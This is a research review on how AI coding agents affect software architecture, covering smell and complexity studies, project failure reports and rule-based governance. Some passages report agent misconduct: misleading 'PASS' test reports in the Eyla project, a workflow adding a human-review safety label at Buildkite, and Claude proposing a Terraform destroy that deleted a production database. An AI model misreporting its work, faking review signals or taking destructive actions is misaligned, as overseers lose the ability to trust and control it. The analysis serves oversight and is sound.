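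### Architectural smells and smell density

An architectural smell is a structural fault visible in a program's dependency graph, which shows which parts of the program use which others. Larsen and Moghaddam used a tool called Arcan to count four types of smell. Suppose the to-do app has grown into a Java program divided into packages, which are named groups of files.

- A cyclic dependency is a loop. The login package uses the storage package to look up accounts, and storage uses login to check permissions, so developers can't test either one alone.
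- An unstable dependency is a package's reliance on one that is less stable than itself.
- A hub-like dependency is a component that uses many others and that many others use, so changes spread easily through it.
- A god component is an oversized package with too many jobs, such as handling tasks, emails and billing.

Stability here depends on a package's position in the graph. A common measure is:

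instability = packages it uses ÷ (packages it uses + packages that use it)

If a storage package uses 2 packages and 8 packages use it, its instability is 2 ÷ (2 + 8), or 0.2. An export package that uses 4 packages and is used by 1 has an instability of 4 ÷ (4 + 1), or 0.8. If storage is the package that uses export, then eight packages rely on storage, which in turn depends on a package that may have to change whenever any of the four packages it uses changes.

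Code smells are faults in smaller units. *The Influence of Code Smells in Efferent Neighbors on Class Stability* (2026) gives the example of a god class (a single overloaded class), as opposed to a god component.

Larger programs usually have more smells, so researchers often adjust for size:

smell density = number of smells ÷ thousands of lines of code

A program with 100,000 lines and 300 smells has a density of 3.0, which was also the median in Larsen and Moghaddam's sample.

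### Difference-in-differences

Established projects tend to collect smells whether or not anyone uses an agent, so a rise after adoption doesn't show that the agent caused it. Comparing adopters with other projects at a single moment doesn't settle the question either, because the adopters may have had more smells to begin with. Difference-in-differences compares how much each group changed. These figures are invented:

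| | Smells before | Smells after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopters | 100 | 112 | +12 (12%) |
| Non-adopters | 80 | 88 | +8 (10%) |

The adopters gained 12 smells and the others gained 8, so the estimated effect is 4 smells. Larsen and Moghaddam use logarithms to compare percentage growth instead. If the adopters' smell count had grown by 10% like the others', it would have reached 110. It reached 112, so the effect is 112 ÷ 110, or an extra 1.8%.

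The method assumes that both groups would have changed at the same rate without agents. Nobody can observe that, but researchers can check whether the groups changed at similar rates before adoption. Even if they did, the estimate may be wrong if adoption coincides with another change. For example, if a team adopts an agent in the month it starts a large new feature, the method will attribute all the extra code to the agent, including code the feature would have needed anyway.

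Teams also adopt agents in different months, so Larsen and Moghaddam used an imputation method. It uses data from the months without agents to predict what each adopter would have looked like if it had not adopted, then compares the prediction with what happened.

### Smells and code growth in 151 Java repositories

Larsen and Moghaddam searched open-source Java projects for traces of agents, such as a context file or a commit message naming Claude as co-author. They paired 90 adopters with 90 projects that had no such traces but were similar on measures such as size, popularity and number of commits. Some projects were lost during the analysis, leaving 74 adopters and 77 non-adopters. These projects averaged about 45,000 lines of code and more than six years of history. Of the adopters, 44 used Claude Code, 15 Cursor, 14 GitHub Copilot and 1 Codex.

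Each project could supply up to 13 monthly snapshots: six from before adoption, one from the month of adoption and six from afterwards. The 1,811 usable snapshots gave these estimates:

| Measure | Effect of adoption | *p* |
|---|---|---|
| Number of smells | +1.1% | 0.82 |
| Lines of code | +12.8% | 0.003 |
| Number of packages | +9.7% | 0.032 |
| Smells per thousand lines | −6.7% | 0.004 |
| Smells per package | −3.1% | 0.064 |

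The *p*-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if adoption had no effect. Before adoption, smell density moved in parallel in the two groups. It was 5.5% lower than expected one month after adoption and about 9.5% lower after six months.

The 95% confidence interval for the change in the number of smells runs from about −8% to +11%, which is wide enough that the study could have missed a moderate rise.

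The total also consists mostly of cyclic dependencies. A snapshot had 333 of them on average and fewer than ten smells of each other type, so even doubling the number of god components would hardly change the total. Larsen and Moghaddam therefore tested each type separately. Unstable dependencies came closest to a clear increase, at 5.8%, but the result was not significant after they corrected for four tests (*p* = 0.128). God components were too rare for a useful test, since 77.5% of snapshots had none.

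### Why a falling density is not an improvement

According to the estimates, the program with 100,000 lines and 300 smells would have 112,800 lines and about 303 smells with an agent. Its density would be 2.7 smells per 1,000 lines instead of 3.0, but only because it would have more code. Developers would have about three more smells to work around.

The program had fewer smells than the 338 it would have had if the extra code had contained them at the same rate as the rest. Larsen and Moghaddam suggest that the new modules fitted in without creating structural faults. But an agent could also lower the density of smells by adding thousands of repetitive lines that don't depend on anything else, and developers would still have to maintain those lines.

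The estimates for smells and code seem to imply a larger fall in density than the one reported. Dividing one by the other gives a fall of about 10%, not 6.7%:

1.011 ÷ 1.128 = 0.896

The main reason is that Larsen and Moghaddam analysed log(density + 1) instead of log(density). Zero has no logarithm, so adding 1 let them keep snapshots without smells. The reported 6.7% is therefore a fall in density plus 1, which is always smaller in percentage terms than the fall in density itself. For a program with a density of 3.0, a fall of 10.4% leaves 2.69. Density plus 1 goes from 4.00 to 3.69, which is a fall of only 7.8%. The gap is wider when the density is low:

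| Density before | Density after a 10.4% fall | Fall in density + 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.90 | 5.2% |
| 3.0 | 2.69 | 7.8% |
| 10.0 | 8.96 | 9.4% |

With a median density of 3.0, an average fall of 6.7% is plausible. When Larsen and Moghaddam dropped the snapshots without smells and used log(density), the fall was 13.0%. This differs from 10.4% because the estimates for smells and code come from all the snapshots and from models that also add 1.

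### More warnings and more complexity

He, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, had already used difference-in-differences to study code quality. They compared 806 GitHub projects that adopted Cursor, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025, with 1,380 similar projects that did not. They counted static-analysis warnings of possible faults and measured cognitive complexity, or how hard the code is to follow. Warnings rose by 30.3% and complexity by 41.6%. Both increases persisted, but the initial increase in code output faded within two months of adoption.

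Both measures are totals, so they tend to grow with the program. In another analysis, He and colleagues modelled how code size and quality affected each other from month to month. In that model, Cursor had no significant effect on warnings beyond the effect of program size, but it still raised complexity by about 9%. Their main estimates also adjusted for lines of code, so the result depends on how the model handles growth.

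The result also depends on the version of difference-in-differences. He and colleagues tried three versions, and two showed significant increases in both warnings and complexity. The third, which analyses each month's adopters separately, showed falls of 10.5% in warnings and 3.8% in complexity, neither significant. Many of the monthly groups were small, which may have made this version too noisy to detect a real increase. He and colleagues advise caution about the quality results for this reason.

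In *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026) extended the work to a wider range of agents. They dated adoption from a project's first pull request by an agent and separated projects that had already used an AI code editor from those that had not.

| | No earlier AI editor (401 projects) | Earlier AI editor (117 projects) |
|---|---|---|
| Commits | +36.3% | +3.1% (not significant) |
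| Warnings | +17.7% | +19.0% (not significant) |
| Complexity | +34.9% | +42.9% |

Projects that already had an AI editor gained almost no speed from agents, but their code still became more complex. Their complexity was already higher than expected two months before the first agent pull request, so something other than agents may have caused part of the rise.

Larsen and Moghaddam describe these effects as larger than those for Cursor, but the averages do not support that. They also compare He and colleagues' 30% rise in warnings with a 28.6% rise in code, and infer that the code got worse per line. But the 28.6% is the rise in lines added each month, not in the program's size. If a program of 100,000 lines normally gains 2,000 lines a month, adding 28.6% more would make it only about 3% larger than expected after six months. The two percentages therefore can't show the number of warnings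 per line.

### How code can worsen while measured architecture does not

Architectural smells depend on which parts of a program use each other, while complexity depends mostly on the code inside each part. If an agent adds repeating tasks to the to-do app in one 200-line function, with nested conditions for weekdays, holidays and time zones, complexity rises but the dependency graph stays the same. One new line that makes storage use login could create a loop in that graph while adding almost no complexity.

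Larsen and Moghaddam suggest an untested explanation, that agents may write more complex code within modules while respecting the boundaries between them. They cite a 2025 analysis by Esposito, Robredo and colleagues, which found that 33.8% of static-analysis warnings never occur alongside an architectural smell. But about two-thirds sometimes do, so the two kinds of fault overlap a good deal.

*Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production* (2026) reports that, by contrast, AI-written changes to production C++ code had 15% more interface and coupling problems than human-written ones, and 8% fewer problems with control flow and structural complexity. These figures cover warnings about individual changes, not architectural smells, but they give some reason to doubt that agents generally respect boundaries.

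The studies' results could also differ because their samples contained different kinds of projects. TypeScript, Python and JavaScript were the most common languages in He and colleagues' sample, which included little Java. Larsen and Moghaddam did not measure complexity in their Java projects, so it may not have risen there.

Existing structure may have helped the Java projects too, because a project with six years of settled packages gives an agent plenty to follow. In Sagenschneider's test, instructions affected where an agent put its code much less in one framework than in the other.

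### Who counts as an adopter

Larsen and Moghaddam identified adopters largely by their context files, so they may have selected teams that already guide their agents. In *A Few Pages of Markdown*, Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) divided the projects that Agarwal and colleagues had studied by whether the repository contained AI configuration, such as a file of coding rules. Where agents were the first AI tool, complexity rose by 52.7% in projects without configuration and by 26.7% in projects with it. Most of Larsen and Moghaddam's Java adopters may have had such configuration, and their architecture might have fared better for the same reasons that complexity rose less.

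This doesn't show that the files prevented harm, because careful teams may be more likely both to write such files and to review an agent's work. Also, among projects with configuration where agents came first, only 3.8% had committed any before the month of adoption. Configuration can't be the whole explanation for the Java result, because every Cursor project in He and colleagues' study had it and complexity still rose.

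A context file is also little evidence of how much an agent did. Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, object that such files don't show which changes an AI wrote. A repository may have one because a developer tried Claude Code for an afternoon and then stopped. Some non-adopters may also have used agents without leaving a trace, and 8 of the 90 matched controls did show signs of AI use during the study.

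Both errors would make the two groups look more alike, so Larsen and Moghaddam treat their estimates as conservative. That is fair for the fall in density, since the true fall would be larger, but the same errors could hide a real increase in the number of smells.

### What the smell counts can miss

Of the 180 matched projects, 29 dropped out, most of them because Arcan ran out of memory or could not handle their structure. The dropouts were concentrated among the largest projects, where poor structure may be especially harmful. Under pessimistic assumptions about the missing projects, the fall in density shrinks to 2.3% and is no longer distinguishable from zero. Larsen and Moghaddam report no such range for the number of smells.

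Some of the remaining projects were hardly active. In 19.3% of the month-to-month comparisons, nobody had changed the code. When Larsen and Moghaddam kept only the 94 most active projects, the fall in density was 4.0% and not significant.

Six months is also a short time in the life of an architecture. The effect on density was still growing when the study ended, and Larsen and Moghaddam say longer studies are needed to show whether smells eventually catch up with the extra code. If they do, the early results were too optimistic.

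The projects were established, so people had probably made most of the main design decisions before the teams adopted agents. An agent that adds a feature to a six-year-old system, for example, rarely chooses the database. Larsen and Moghaddam's study includes no projects like the to-do app, whose developer let the agent choose everything on the first day.

Even a perfect count of architectural smells would not show whether a design suits its purpose. If someone replaced the hospital app's SQLite with PostgreSQL, the storage package would probably still use one database library, and the other packages would still use storage. The dependency graph would look the same, although only one version might survive a server failure. The login token's thirty-day lifetime is a number in a file, so it doesn't affect the graph either, and both the personal app and the hospital app could have no smells.

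Other static measures have similar limitations. In the benchmarks of *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026), agents completed follow-on tasks less often when they built on agent code than on human code, but static measures of maintainability explained little of the difference. The clearest sign of it in the code was subtle changes in behaviour, which a dependency graph doesn't record.

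Larsen and Moghaddam conclude that their findings do not support stricter architectural safeguards in the short term. That is reasonable for these four smells in projects like the ones they studied, but it does not extend to choices they did not measure, such as the database or the login token.

### Longer periods and new projects

*Does AI-Assisted Development Homogenize Software?* (Marchezan, Lefeuvre and colleagues, 2026) makes the longest comparison, using snapshots of 50 established Java and Python projects from 2021, 2024 and 2026. All 50 had adopted agents by 2026. Code smells per function were 7.3% lower in 2026 than in 2021, and complexity per function did not change significantly.

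These figures are also densities, so the same caution applies. The number of functions in a typical project grew by about 7 to 9% a year, or about 40% over roughly four and a half years. A project with 7.3% fewer code smells per function would therefore have about 30% more code smells in total. Its total complexity would be about 40% higher even if the average function was no more complex. Marchezan and colleagues had no comparison group of non-adopters, so they can't say how much of any change came from AI.

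Liu and colleagues avoided the problem of vague adoption dates by following individual changes. They collected 302,600 commits with an AI tool named in their Git records and checked the code before and after each one. The AI-written commits introduced 484,366 issues, mostly code smells, and 22.7% of the issues the researchers tracked were still in the latest versions of their projects. The researchers examined only AI-written commits, so they couldn't tell whether issues introduced by people last longer.

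Other researchers have measured how often people later change an agent's code, but the results are hard to interpret. *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (2026) found that over about six months, developers and agents changed AI-generated files less often than human-written ones. The files may have been good, or people may have rarely used them or struggled to understand them. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026), code by the agent Devin appeared to last longer than human code or to need changing sooner, depending on the measure. Results also varied between projects. In one, later commits modified 17% of the lines that agents had written under human supervision and 93% of the human lines. In another, the figures were 73% and 1%.

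Research on new projects is at an earlier stage. *Can AI Agents Generate Microservices?* (2026) had agents build small services from scratch, and their code was 15 to 40% less complex than the baseline. This result applies to the services when they were new, and complexity within a service is a poor measure of how well it works with the others. Benchmarks that make agents extend their own code suggest that code may get worse after a good start.

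No published study appears to follow projects begun with agents alongside similar ones begun without them. Such a study could use the 83 open-source projects described in *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs* (2026), which were developed with AI code editors and are mostly small or medium-sized. Many began between June and September 2025, so they could now have more than a year of history. Finding a comparison group will be harder, because so many developers now use agents.

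## Project reports: how unexamined design decisions came to light

The people who run a system may discover that its team chose the wrong database, which a dependency graph can't show. Several of them have published accounts of projects in which an AI tool made design decisions that nobody examined at the time. Such an account can show that a failure is possible and how it happened, but not how common it is, because nobody knows how many similar projects went well.

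### Eyla: 86 subsystems and an untested premise

In *Eyla*, Arif (2026) describes an attempt to build a language model that would keep a consistent identity when users tried to talk it into being something else. Arif originally planned a conventional approach, training LLaMA 3.1 8B, an openly available model, a little further on about 24,000 examples of how the new model should answer. The budget was $130 and the schedule was four weeks.

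Arif, who is not a programmer, directed Claude Code and Cursor and wrote none of the code. In the first week, the assistant built a custom structure, which ended up wrapped around a much smaller model, LLaMA 3.2 1B. The assistant added memory modules in the second week and 86 "brain subsystems" over the next nine. After 12 weeks, the project had more than 80 files, and the model's answers were indistinguishable from those of the original LLaMA. When Arif asked the model who it was, it replied that it was doing well. Arif puts the cost at over $1,000 in the text and at $700 to $1,100 in a table.

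The only training run that finished adjusted how much the subsystems influenced the model, and their influence changed by less than 2%. The run used none of the 24,000 examples, so the project never tested its basic premise that training on them would give the model an identity.

Arif had accepted reports such as "32/32 PASS", but the tests only checked that the model wrote coherent English, which LLaMA could already do. Another script should have compared the trained model with the original, but it compared neighbouring layers of the same model and automatically passed small models. Claude Opus 4.6 eventually found this and other faults in an audit described as independent, although the agent that wrote the code came from the same company.

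Arif blames the assistant for adding complexity in every session without suggesting a test of the premise. However, Arif's own design called for eight subsystems inspired by biology, including one that consolidated memories during "sleep". The paper doesn't reproduce the conversations, so readers can't tell how many of the 86 were the agent's idea. Arif also believes a skilled engineer following the original plan would have had results within a week, but nobody has tried it.

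### Student teams that lost track of their own code

People who can program may still lose control of a design if the technology is new to them. *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* followed 43 software engineering students whose teams each built a web application from scratch in a semester. Nearly all rated their programming skills highly at the start, but 20 had no web development experience.

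In focus groups, students repeatedly denied letting AI make architectural decisions. Yet one wrote in a survey that they had used AI to find out which files a working backend (the part of the application that runs on the server) needed and what to put in them. These files determine the backend's modules and how the rest of the application communicates with them. The student had let AI make an architectural decision, perhaps thinking of it as ordinary setup.

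The problems appeared when students had to fix code they couldn't follow. One described clearing an error, getting a new one, and not knowing whether this was progress. Another was short of time and switched to a different AI model instead of working out the fault, but got similar answers. A third had not managed to find the cause of a problem, but switching models solved it at once. In each case the student depended on AI at least as much as before.

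One team accepted whatever the AI produced until the project "failed spectacularly" around the first deadline. All its members then spent three hours watching tutorials on NestJS, the framework they were using. They concluded that the AI couldn't handle NestJS without more guidance, and used the AI more cautiously afterwards. They couldn't judge the code until they knew something about the framework.

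Other students' problems included a loss of motivation, and several said the finished work didn't feel like theirs. These problems hardly showed up in the multiple-choice surveys, where almost everyone said that AI had saved time or helped them reach their goals. The researchers say they can't count how many students lost control of their code. They also excluded teams with personal conflicts or members who didn't contribute from the focus groups, so the worst projects may be missing.

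### Data isolation that people had to add

Experienced developers can catch this kind of fault if they have written down what the system must do. In *Context Before Code*, Shuvo, Islam and colleagues (2026) describe two systems they built mainly by prompting a language model. They agreed on the requirements before they started.

The first system lets organisations set up projects, each with its own users, documents and AI assistant. People in one project must never see another's data, but early versions of the generated code left out the filter that limits database queries to one project. In the hospital's to-do app, the equivalent would be a request for "tasks due today" that returned tasks from every ward. A test with only one ward would pass with or without the filter.

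Shuvo and colleagues therefore created several organisations and tried to access one from another, both through the website and through direct requests to the server. They also read the database queries. They added explicit project checks wherever these were missing.

The generated code also ran long jobs while users waited. This slowed large uploads in the second system, which answers questions about academic documents. Early versions cited sources without checking that the cited passages supported the answer. The developers moved the slow jobs into the background and added a citation check.

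Shuvo and colleagues write that their prompts included architectural constraints, but also that isolation rules were usually missing from the code unless someone had specified them. This leaves it unclear whether the model didn't follow the rules or never received them. Better prompts would help only if the rules were missing from the prompts. Shuvo and colleagues don't report the number of defects or estimate the hours spent on repairs, and they were judging systems they had built themselves.

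### A program whose AI-written tests caught errors

An agent's own tests can be useful, though Eyla's were not. *Between the Commits* (Leith, 2026) analyses the history of Extractor, a 21,000-line program that works out the format of messages used inside Apple's software. Claude wrote all the code and all 1,467 tests, following 678 instructions from the user.

Errors that an agent fixes before saving its work don't appear in the version history. Leith looked for them in the session transcripts by finding tests that failed and then passed after an edit. On 15 of the 105 occasions when Claude wrote code (14.3%), the tests exposed a genuine error. Only four of these errors were faults in the program. Eight were in the tests, and three were tests that Claude had failed to update after a correct change.

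The 14.3% excludes any errors that the tests missed, which may have occurred on some of the other 90 occasions. But Extractor did have some outside checks. For example, a standard tool rejected output in an invalid format, and the program could decode the same input in two ways and compare the results. The obvious outside check for Eyla was a comparison with the original LLaMA, but the faulty script never made one.

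Leith also measured how often Claude's statements to the user were accurate. Two AI models scored them, with a person checking a sample of the verdicts. These are the results from one of the two scorers:

| Type of statement | Accurate |
|---|---|
| Reporting a fact | 94.3% |
| Explaining how existing code works | 91.1% |
| Diagnosing the cause of a problem | 89.3% |
| Proposing a design fix | 79.4% |

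Claude's design proposals look much less reliable than its facts, but most of the gap comes from how Leith counted them. Of 712 proposals, 565 worked, 40 failed or needed changes, and the user declined the other 107. The 79.4% counts every declined proposal as inaccurate. Leith also gives a figure without them:

565 ÷ (712 − 107) = 93.4%

A user may decline a sound proposal because it costs too much or isn't worth the trouble. If all 107 declined proposals would have worked, the success rate would be 94.4%, and if none would have, it would be 79.4%. The scoring also doesn't show whether a different design would have been better than the one the user adopted.

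In one case, Claude proposed raising a limit on how much code Extractor scanned, and said that no other setting of this kind would help. The user asked for a trial first. Claude tested the original limit and two higher ones, up to 30 times as large, on 752 cases, and the higher limits recovered nothing more. Asking for the trial let the user avoid a useless change without needing to know the right answer. The real fault was elsewhere, and Claude fixed it the same day.

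### Faults that reached users

Buildkite, a company that runs automated builds and tests for software teams, traced a service disruption partly to a change written with AI. According to its post-mortem, a workflow using a language model generated an instruction to rename a database column. Renaming a column on a live service is risky because any server still running the old code will look for the old name.

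At Buildkite, engineers are supposed to add the label `safety_assured` to a risky database change to confirm that they have considered the danger and prepared for it. This time the workflow added the label. An automated warning also appeared, but it was a general one that had become easy to ignore after dozens of routine changes. The rename was in the same pull request as the code that depended on it, so reviewers could more easily overlook it, and the tests never ran the old code against the renamed column.

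An engineer could have made the same mistake by hand, and a column name matters much less than the choice of a database. But the AI also added a false sign that a person had thought about the risk.

The founder of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had said publicly that he had a vision for the technical architecture but didn't write any of the code. In *Hacking Moltbook*, the security company Wiz describes finding the site's database open to the public in January 2026. The site's code contained a key to the database, which is normal for that type of database if access rules limit what the key can do. Moltbook had no such rules, so anyone with the key could read 1.5 million login tokens, 35,000 email addresses and agents' private messages, and could edit posts. Moltbook's team closed the gaps in just over three hours, in several rounds, as Wiz found more exposed data.

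Wiz was an outsider, so its report shows that the flaw existed but not how it arose. The AI may have left out the access rules, or the founder may have skipped a step the AI recommended.

According to Fortune (2026), a Wiz researcher said the company had found the same exposure in many other vibe-coded applications. Moltbook was therefore not unique, but estimating how common the exposure is would require knowing how many applications Wiz examined, and judging whether vibe coding makes it more common would require a comparison with applications that people wrote. Published accounts can't supply a rate either. Arif argues that developers tend to publish successes and discard failures, but online complaints about AI-generated code may bias the accounts in the opposite direction.

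Suppose 10 of 200 AI-built applications (5%) fail badly. If people write accounts of half the failures and a tenth of the successes, 5 of the 24 accounts (21%) will describe failures. If they write accounts of a tenth of the failures and half the successes, only 1 of the 96 accounts (1%) will describe a failure.

A design can also work well until many more people use it. In Every's *When Your Vibe Coded App Goes Viral* (2026), the company's chief executive, Dan Shipper, describes the launch of Proof, a document editor for people and AI agents. Shipper had built it mostly with OpenAI's Codex and GPT-5.4, and he didn't understand its roughly 140,000 lines of code. Proof had been stable enough for Every's staff and a small group of subscribers. After the public launch, users created more than 4,000 documents, and the app kept crashing and locking them out of their work.

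Shipper had realised a week into the final version that GPT-5.4 lacked information about the recommended ways to use Yjs, the library that lets several people edit a document at once, and so missed what he calls "some obvious architectural deficiencies". Asking the model to research these practices online before building mostly solved this. He doesn't say which deficiencies caused the crashes, so a link between the design and the outage is plausible but not fully established. Proof took almost a week to become more or less stable. A test with thousands of simulated users might have revealed the problem before the launch.

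### Whose decision it was

An AI assistant's design advice is sometimes better than the person's decision. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, the owner of the online course site DataTalks.Club, writing as alexeyondata, describes moving another website to Amazon's cloud in February 2026. Claude advised him to keep the new site's infrastructure separate from the course platform's, but he combined them to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

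He managed both with Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud resources and keeps a record of what exists. That record was still on his old computer, so Terraform treated the existing infrastructure as missing and started creating duplicates. He stopped it and asked Claude to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he gave Claude an archive from the old computer, and didn't notice when Claude replaced the current record with the old one, which listed the whole course platform. Claude then proposed using Terraform's `destroy` command, saying it would be "cleaner and simpler", and he let the command run.

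The command deleted the platform's database, which held two and a half years of coursework, along with its automatic backups. Amazon's support staff found a copy that he couldn't see and restored it after 24 hours. He had upgraded his support plan to get faster help, which raised his cloud bill by about 10%.

The owner accepts the blame for relying too much on the agent, but he had also rejected its sound advice about the architecture. He then approved an unsound action without checking what it would delete. Separate infrastructure would probably have protected the course platform from a mistake with the new site.

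People who agree on what happened can still disagree about whether AI was the cause. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, relays a Financial Times report that an internal Amazon document linked outages on its shopping site to AI, and that the reference was later deleted. Amazon disputes this coverage. It acknowledges that one outage involved an AI tool but says that none involved AI-written code. In that outage, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon's systems let the error affect more than it should have. Amazon calls this a user error with a cause unrelated to AI, but a researcher could count it as overreliance because the engineer acted on the tool's wrong advice.

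## Governance by written rules and automated checks, and how well these work

In several of these projects, nothing prompted people to examine a design decision until it caused trouble. A team can prompt this examination earlier by giving its agents written rules and running automated checks on their work. The evidence suggests that these measures are good at preserving decisions already made and precisely stated, but help much less with decisions that nobody has thought about.

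### Three layers

Konrad and colleagues sketch a framework with three layers, each matching tools that developers already have.

- Constraints limit what the agent may do. Teams usually write them in a context file, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md.
- Conformance checks compare the agent's work with the constraints. A team might have the agent propose a plan before it writes code, or run a fitness function afterwards. A fitness function is an automated test that a system still obeys a stated architectural rule.
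- The knowledge layer supplies what the agent needs to know about the existing design, through maps of the repository and architecture decision records (ADRs).

Konrad and colleagues also suggest warning developers about consequences before the agent writes any code. For their second chatbot, the warning would have been that structured output adds about 330 lines and two new ways to fail. They did not test their proposed framework, but other researchers have since tested several of its parts.

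### One rule in all three layers

Konrad and colleagues give "no new database dependencies without review" as an example of a constraint. Suppose the hospital has moved its to-do app to PostgreSQL, and a developer asks an agent to let staff search old tasks. The agent could search them in PostgreSQL or copy them into a separate SQLite file.

The context file needs only one line: "Do not add a database dependency without a review. See ADR 7." The ADR gives the reasons, using the five parts that Cognitect proposed:

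| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Title | ADR 7: Keep all data in one PostgreSQL database |
| Context | Staff need the app back within a minute of a server failure, with no saved tasks lost. |
| Decision | Store everything in PostgreSQL, with a live copy on a second server. Review any proposal for another database. |
| Status | Accepted |
| Consequences | The team has one database to secure and recover. Some features will take longer to build. |

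A fitness function then runs on every proposed change:

```
databases = ["sqlite3", "pg", "mysql2", "mongodb"]

for each package that the change adds:
    if package is in databases and no accepted ADR approves it:
        block the change
        show "New database: ask for a review (see ADR 7)"
```

The line in the context file can stop the agent from choosing SQLite, but only if the agent follows it. The ADR can't block a change, but a person, or an agent that reads it, can use it to judge whether an exception would be reasonable. For example, using SQLite for a search index that the app can rebuild from PostgreSQL puts no saved tasks at risk. If the agent adds SQLite anyway, the fitness function blocks the change, whether or not the agent read the context file or the ADR.

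The check can miss new storage because it looks only for packages on its list. Python comes with an SQLite module, so a Python version of the app could start using SQLite without adding a package. Checking import statements as well would catch that, but not an agent that saves tasks in its own file format or sends them to a hosted database over the web. Agents do build their own storage, as Claude Fable 5 often did when Amplifying asked it for caching.

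An agent that can edit the repository could also write an ADR and mark it "accepted", much as Buildkite's workflow applied a label meant for engineers. The check should therefore require an approval that the agent can't change, such as one given by a person on the code-hosting site.

Even a check without gaps doesn't test whether the decision was right. If ADR 7 had approved SQLite on a single server, the same check would have allowed SQLite and blocked PostgreSQL. A different fitness function could switch off a test server and fail if the app took more than a minute to recover. That would expose the problem with SQLite, but someone would first have to specify the one-minute limit, and the test couldn't show whether a minute is short enough for a hospital.

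The agent chose the to-do app's database in its first session, when the repository probably contained no rules or checks. A team that wants protection from the first day has to start its projects from a template that already includes them.

### Whether the rules match the code

A common objection to written rules is that they go out of date. Ghimire and Damian tested this in 3,346 open-source projects by comparing two kinds of statement in the projects' context files with the code: path claims, which name a file or folder, and dependency rules, which limit what each part of the code may import.

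The path claims were mostly right. The researchers' program could not find the paths in 5.3% of 41,090 claims, but a manual check of a sample showed that only 42% of these were real errors:

estimated error rate = 5.3% × 0.42 = 2.2%

The rate for READMEs, which developers write for people, was 3.5%. Of 44,732 claims that were correct when written, 2.6% became wrong over a median of 1.7 months. Developers or their agents fixed 61% of those, usually in the same commit that moved the code. The rest were still wrong when the study ended, after a median of 59 days. The study can't show how accurate the files remain over several years.

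Dependency rules differed in that existing code already broke at least 33 of the 184 (18%) on the day they were written. Only four held at first and appeared to fail later. For 26 of the 33, all the code that broke the rule was older than the project's first context file. Rules about outside libraries, which include most database rules, failed from the start more often than rules about a project's own modules (24% versus 15%).

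Many of these rules seem to describe the architecture a team wants. One project banned a library of interface components that its developers were removing, and offending imports fell from 132 to 74. Another banned a Go data-handling library from its business code, which imported it 107 times both when the rule was written and at the end of the study. An agent working in that project has a rule against the library and existing code that uses it, and the study did not test which the agent would follow.

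Ghimire and Damian recommend marking such rules as goals and using an automated check where a rule matters. They cite a project that ran a conformance check on every change and whose developers fixed the violations before each release. A check on a half-finished migration has to allow for old code, or it will fail from the first day. The database check above does this by looking only at packages that a change adds.

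These measures deal with code that departs from a rule, but they don't help when the rule itself is out of date. A check may make that problem worse by enforcing a decision after the reasons for it no longer apply. An ADR is useful because it records the circumstances in which the decision was made. If the hospital later decides that staff can wait an hour after a failure, anyone who reads ADR 7 can see that the case for a second server is weaker.

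Many rules are also too vague for a program to check. Ghimire and Damian identified 357 sentences as dependency rules but could turn only 176 of them into checks. They then examined by hand 40 rules that their checker had passed, and found that it had missed violations of 5.

### Whether agents follow the rules

Studies disagree about how well agents follow context files. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) found that agents generally followed the instructions and tested and explored more as a result, but that the files did not significantly improve their success on coding tasks.

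Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, found that agents followed instructions much less often in real projects. They collected 621 versions of context files from 268 repositories and examined the commits that agents made while each version was in effect. A language model wrote a small program to check each suitable instruction. They were able to test 2,053 instructions against at least one relevant commit.

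On average, agents complied with an instruction in 59.8% of the relevant commits, but few instructions were near that average. Agents always followed 54.4% of the instructions and never followed 37.3%. Average compliance was 38.2% for the 40 instructions about architecture, but 40 is too few to establish that agents follow architectural rules less often than other rules.

These figures are rough. When one of the researchers inspected 94 of the checking programs, 27 did not test the instruction properly. Typically, the program had treated an example in the context file as a requirement, so it could easily report that agents never follow an instruction they usually follow. Other programs reported compliance when they found nothing to check, which overstates compliance. 26% of the instructions had only one relevant commit, so their score had to be 0% or 100%. But the split remained among instructions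 with at least five relevant commits, 86% of which scored 0% or 100%.

Ghimire and Damian's results look far better for agents. Of 1,728 agent-assisted commits that could have broken a dependency rule, only 5 did (0.29%), compared with 9 of 5,752 other commits (0.16%). With so few violations, the difference could be chance. The two studies counted different things, so the low rate doesn't contradict Voria and colleagues' findings. Most commits give an agent no reason to import a forbidden module, so it can comply by doing nothing, whereas an instruction to put every new service in a certain folder or to write a test for it requires action. The database rule is a prohibition, so agents may obey it more reliably than Voria and colleagues' average suggests.

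Session length may also matter. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) varied the size and number of context files, the position of an instruction, and whether another instruction contradicted it. According to Ghimire and Damian, none of these factors changed how well agents complied, but compliance fell as a session went on. Moving the database rule to the top of the file is therefore unlikely to help much.

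If agents ignore some rules, a team can enforce the important ones with automated checks. *ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) describes a system that turns a context file into executable checks. The system intercepts forbidden commands, searches the code for forbidden patterns and examines the dependency graph. The agent sees each violation immediately and can correct it.

Sharma illustrates the system with the context file for Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor. One rule bans a particular build command, so the system blocks it and names the approved alternative. Another forbids one component from changing another's data. The system can't check this from file names or imports, so a language model judges the code and issues a warning without blocking the change.

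On 300 repair tasks from 12 repositories, agents complied with 88.3% of constraints when they used ContextCov's checks, 67.0% when they had only the written instructions, and 50.3% when the feedback came from a language model's reflection on the work. The checks did not make the agents worse at the repairs. The tasks all involved existing systems, so the experiment didn't test the choices an agent makes when it starts a new one.

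### What architectural guidance changes

Canedo (2026), in *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents*, tested agents by having them build a new task management system with separate services for users, projects, tasks, comments and notifications. The services had to communicate through an event bus, which passes messages between them, instead of calling each other directly.

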